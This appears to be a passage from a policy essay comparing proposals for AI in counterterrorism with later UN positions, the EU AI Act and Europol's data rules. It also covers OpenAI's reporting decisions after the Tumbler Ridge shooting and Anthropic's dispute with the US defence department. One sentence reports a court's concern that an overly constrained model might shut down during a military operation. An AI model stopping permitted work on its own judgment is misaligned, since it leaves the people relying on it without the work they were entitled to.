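In February 2026 a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, carried out one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings. The authorities have not established that it was terrorism, but it raises the same question about when a company must call the police. OpenAI had banned an account linked to the shooter in June 2025 over violent content, without alerting the police. It later said it had seen no credible or imminent plan, and that reporting too readily could harm young people and invade users' privacy. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued, saying that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The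 province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI's worry about false reports is reasonable, and nobody can be sure that a call would have prevented the attack. But the company had already found the account, so a duty to report it would not have required extra surveillance. A duty like Article 18 would have replaced OpenAI's own threshold with a public one, though the company's staff would still have had to judge whether a crime was likely.

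In January 2026 the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and the administration insisted that a technology company should not control military operations.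 In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and called the government's record "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of an overly constrained model shutting down during a military operation. The judges wrote that it was for the president and the secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals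 court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

The department and Amodei may mean different things by "mass surveillance". If buying and analysing commercial records is lawful, a contract for all lawful purposes permits it, whatever the department says about surveillance it considers illegal. McKendrick found this same loophole in 2019. Her doubts about corporate promises apply to Anthropic too, because its refusal doesn't bind other suppliers and Amodei offered to help the department switch to one. A statute on the use of purchased data would bind the department whichever supplier it chose. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit on some uses, and the appeals court's ruling makes refusing much more expensive.

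## How do later UN and EU positions compare?

McKendrick wrote for liberal democracies with working courts and parliaments. UN bodies have since addressed the same subject for all member states, whatever their institutions, and the EU has passed a binding law on AI. The UN has no single position. Member states have used the General Assembly and the Security Council to encourage one another to use new technology against terrorism, while the independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council have tried to restrict that use.

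### What UN member states have agreed

The General Assembly adopted its Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy in 2006 and reviews it every two or three years in resolutions that do not bind states. In the original text, states resolved to coordinate their work against terrorism on the internet while "respecting human rights", according to a report on using AI for that work by UNCCT and UNICRI, UN bodies for counterterrorism and for research on crime. In the 2016 review, states added that interference with privacy needs a proper legal basis, effective oversight and a means of redress. Neither text covers error rates or who must decide what happens after a model flags someone.

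The UN's 2023 counterterrorism review called for wider use of AI and digital technologies to catch up with terrorists' innovations, according to *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, a Just Security article by staff of Privacy International and Statewatch, which both campaign against excessive surveillance. A year later, the General Assembly passed a separate resolution on non-military AI. It asked states not to use systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to those rights. The article urged states to include that rule in the next counterterrorism review.

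Ben Saul, the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, describes the negotiations over the review of the UN counterterrorism strategy in ICCT's *A House Divided* (2026). Some delegations wanted to expand the passages on AI, border security and "behavioural insights", while many others wanted stronger human rights protections. On 1 July 2026, the review went to a vote for the first time in the strategy's 20 years. Only three states voted against, but the majority could agree only to carry over the 2023 text. That text predates the General Assembly's resolution on AI, so it still calls for more AI without including the limit the resolution later set. Kimari, Alexion and Homstad (2026), in *What's Next After U.N. Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform*, also conclude that the review left human rights protections weak.

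The 2023 text may have only a modest practical effect. Saul points out that no mechanism checks whether states implement its 123 operative paragraphs. On the day of the vote, the EU, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates held a United Nations side event on adapting counterterrorism policy to the opportunities and risks of AI.

The Security Council can bind states, and its resolution 2396 of 2017 required every state to develop systems for collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images, to identify terrorists. In *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies*, Saul's predecessor, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin (2023), questioned whether this was proportionate. Intelligence services had warned of perhaps hundreds of fighters leaving Iraq and Syria, and the Council responded with a mandate covering everyone who crosses a border.

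The UN also gives states goTravel, software for collecting and analysing airline passenger records. Just Security reports that goTravel does not currently include AI, but that the UN has indicated the next version may include it. The programme behind the software has no human rights monitoring of its own and relies on each country's system of redress. In Azerbaijan, the UN advised on legislation and helped to open a passenger information centre in 2022, although goTravel is not yet live there. Amnesty International later reported that the government had imprisoned 300 political activists. The software did not cause those arrests, but the case shows why safeguards that depend on national courts may fail when an international body spreads the technology.

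In 2026, on the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks, the UN Security Council expressed deep concern about terrorists' use of new technologies and recognised that innovation may offer "significant opportunities" for counterterrorism. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions no conditions on how states should use those opportunities.

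### Ní Aoláin's case against exceptional powers

Ní Aoláin, an Irish law professor, argues that governments promise to use intrusive technology only against exceptional threats when they introduce it, but rarely keep that promise. States that began collecting biometrics at borders to find terrorists now use them to regulate migrants. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used counterterrorism tools for public health. More than 1,000 American police departments have adopted drones, which were previously used on battlefields.

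McKendrick expects the same functional creep, but would limit it by allowing only pre-authorised models to access a dataset. Such controls cannot fully answer Ní Aoláin's objection that states have never agreed on an international definition of terrorism, so each can define it to suit itself. If a government classes journalists as terrorists, a rule that analysts may use a dataset only against terrorism does not protect them. The objection is weaker in a democracy whose courts review the definition, though a later government could still widen it.

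Her report also contains an example in which limits on data use failed altogether. When coalition forces left Afghanistan in August 2021, the Taliban obtained biometric devices that American troops had abandoned, along with extensive personal data, and had no reason to obey those limits. Keeping data in separate stores and deleting records quickly, as McKendrick proposes, would reduce such a loss, but only collecting less data would prevent it.

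Ní Aoláin is much more specific than McKendrick about oversight. She wants independent bodies to have direct access to the intelligence services' operational systems so that they can make random checks, carry out unannounced inspections, and run their own partly automated controls. They would examine audit trails of the kind McKendrick recommends, verify that agencies delete data, and receive alerts when agencies share intelligence with foreign partners. She also insists that governments pay for this, because an overseer without staff or technical skill cannot keep up with agencies that are adopting machine learning.

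According to JURIST's *UN concerned about human rights violations committed through use of counter-terrorism technologies* (2023), she urged states not to base suspicion on AI predictions alone. This is close to McKendrick's position, which would let an official open an investigation in response to an AI flag after looking at the case. The two may differ on how much the official must find first.

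UN News' *Counter-terrorism 'rhetoric' used to justify rise of surveillance technology* (2023) reports Ní Aoláin's call for a pause on intrusive, high-risk technologies until adequate safeguards exist. Before the pause can end for remote biometric recognition in public places, such as facial recognition by street cameras, the authorities must show that they comply with privacy standards and that the system has no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. This resembles McKendrick's validation, but Ní Aoláin also wants use to stop until the conditions are met.

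She proposes banning spyware, which infiltrates phones and computers, unless it requires users to select each type of data to monitor and keeps a permanent record of everything they do that nobody can edit. She also wants large penalties for technology companies that neglect to assess their effects on human rights. UN Geneva (2023) recorded that when she presented the report, many speakers thanked her and agreed that new technologies could be dangerous, while reaffirming their commitment to fighting terrorism.

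### Saul's starting point

In New York in October 2025, Saul launched his position paper on AI in counterterrorism, with Swiss funding. Just Security quotes his argument in the paper that earlier technologies brought "new waves of human rights violations" against activists, journalists and political opponents, and that there is good reason to expect the same from AI. Starling Lab (2026), a research centre that gave evidence to him, quotes his warning that AI-driven mass surveillance can suppress dissidents and minorities.

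The UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), the concept note for a later event in Geneva, adopts the General Assembly's rule that states must not deploy AI that cannot comply with human rights law or that poses undue risks to rights. It also rejects the exemptions that some recent laws give to national security, border security, the military and the police. It adds that many systems are still unproven in real conditions, and that companies profiting from the investment boom may overstate what their systems can do.

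In *How AI is reshaping counter-terrorism and why human oversight matters*, Oostrom-Kwok reports that Saul recommends specific legal frameworks, effective human control and independent regulators with enough expertise to monitor the technology, for systems that states may deploy. He also wants algorithms to be explainable and transparent, so that people can complain and seek a remedy. McKendrick asks for less transparency. She would publish figures on a model's performance but keep its workings secret. Secrecy helps because a terrorist who learns why the software flagged him can change his behaviour. An agency could instead give the explanation to a court or regulator, though Saul notes that people may never know a system has profiled them.

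The rule against deployment does not specify which systems it forbids. A permanent search of a whole population's phone records might be one, but that depends on whether the search is necessary and proportionate, which courts decide case by case. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) similarly advises states to withhold or prohibit systems whose risks they cannot effectively mitigate, and identifies policing and border control among the high-risk areas. OHCHR also wants binding human rights standards in public contracts, since private companies supply much of the AI that governments use. A contract could require a supplier to provide the test results McKendrick asks for.

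Saul published a second position paper, on facial recognition, in June 2026. Its full title, given in Nexa's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), covers law enforcement, counterterrorism and national security together, which fits his objection to treating security agencies separately.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a national security exemption that both Special Rapporteurs opposed. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body uses them, so an intelligence service searching for terrorists is normally outside the Act. Ní Aoláin had asked the EU to remove this exclusion from the draft. According to Just Security, Saul called the EU's approach promising, provided that legislators avoided excessive exceptions of this kind.

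The exclusion depends on what the system is used for, not on who runs it. If police use an intelligence service's model for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. But counterterrorism is often both police work and national security work, so a government has an incentive to classify it as national security. The EU has therefore kept the division between agencies that McKendrick's single set of rules would have ended.

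For police, Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids the sale or use of AI that assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. This could rule out much of what McKendrick proposes, because her automated first stage might flag someone purely for a pattern in their calls and travel. Adding a human reviewer may not make this lawful. The Act's exception covers software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime, and at her first stage such facts do not yet exist.

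The ban does not cover software that predicts where an attack will happen but does not profile individuals. A police force might also argue that the ban does not cover a program like SKYNET, because it detects people who are already terrorist couriers and does not predict future crimes. That argument could be disputed, because "assess or predict the risk" of an offence could cover both detection and prediction.

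Article 5 also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that include a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack. A country must first pass a law permitting such use. The police may then look only for specific people, and need prior approval from a court or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. In an urgent case they may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. Ní Aoláin went further and wanted a moratorium on the technology, with no exception for terrorism, until the authorities had shown that it was accurate and fair.

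These bans have applied since February 2025. The Act treats other police profiling as high-risk, along with predictions of offending that do not rest solely on profiling. Developers must examine their data for bias, state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, report its performance for particular groups. The system must keep logs, and trained people must be able to override it. Public bodies must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties closely resemble the validation and human review that McKendrick recommends, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As adopted, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many older systems comply.

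The Act's high-risk rules also set no minimum accuracy figure, requiring only an "appropriate" level. Developers of most police systems may certify their own products, though an independent national authority can investigate afterwards. Judging by the American risk-assessment tools that McKendrick cites, self-certification seems to be a serious weakness.

### Europol's large datasets

The AI Act covers Europol because it does law enforcement and has no national security role of its own. Its data rules come from a separate regulation, and their recent history resembles the exchange McKendrick recommends. National police forces had been sending Europol very large datasets that included people with no established link to crime. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that oversees EU bodies, ordered Europol to delete such data if it had not established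 a link within six months.

EU legislators overrode much of that decision in June. The amended regulation lets Europol take 18 months to sort a dataset, or up to three years in justified cases. Europol may also keep and analyse data about people with no known link to crime for as long as that supports a specific investigation. An independent overseer with binding powers had found this practice unlawful. Parliaments are entitled to change the law in response, but this means an overseer can enforce limits on access only while legislators want them.

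The same amendment lets Europol use personal data to develop, train and test algorithms. Europol must copy the data into an isolated environment, may not use the results to take measures against the people concerned, and must erase the copies when the project ends. These rules prevent an experiment from becoming an investigation, but McKendrick's early experiments would still be intrusive. In April 2025 the European Commission said it would propose a further overhaul of Europol's mandate in 2026.

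### Control of use or a ban on deployment

| | McKendrick | Saul | AI Act, for police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Wider access to less intrusive data about everyone | Warns that mass surveillance suppresses dissent | Left mainly to data protection law |
| Testing before use | Accuracy and fairness, including for subgroups | No deployment if a system cannot comply with human rights law | Mostly by the developer, from December 2027 |
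| Human decision | Required for any intervention | Effective human control | Human oversight, from December 2027 |
| Independent oversight | No plan for an overseer | Regulators with technical expertise | Independent national authority |
| Remedy | Possible redress for data kept without reason | Explanations that let people complain | Complaints, and explanations of some decisions |
| Outright bans | None on a type of system | Systems that cannot comply or pose undue risks | Crime prediction solely from profiling; most live facial recognition |

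The AI Act does not cite McKendrick's paper, nor do Ní Aoláin's recommendations or the concept note on Saul's. Her paper and these later positions all draw on the same human rights tests, which would produce similar safeguards anyway, so the similarities are not evidence of her influence.

McKendrick and Saul disagree mainly about what a state must establish before it goes ahead with a system. McKendrick would allow wider access to data in exchange for strict control of its use, while Saul first asks whether the system can comply with human rights law. If it cannot, in Saul's view, audit trails and human reviewers do not make it acceptable, however many terrorists it finds. McKendrick could accept that principle and argue that her system would comply, but to show this she would need experiments on real people's data.

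Saul supports a ban on deployment, which does not expressly forbid a state from building a model and testing it on old records. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a system enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. So neither settles whether a government may take the records of people it does not suspect in order to test a model. Europol's regulation does settle this, but only for data the agency already lawfully holds.
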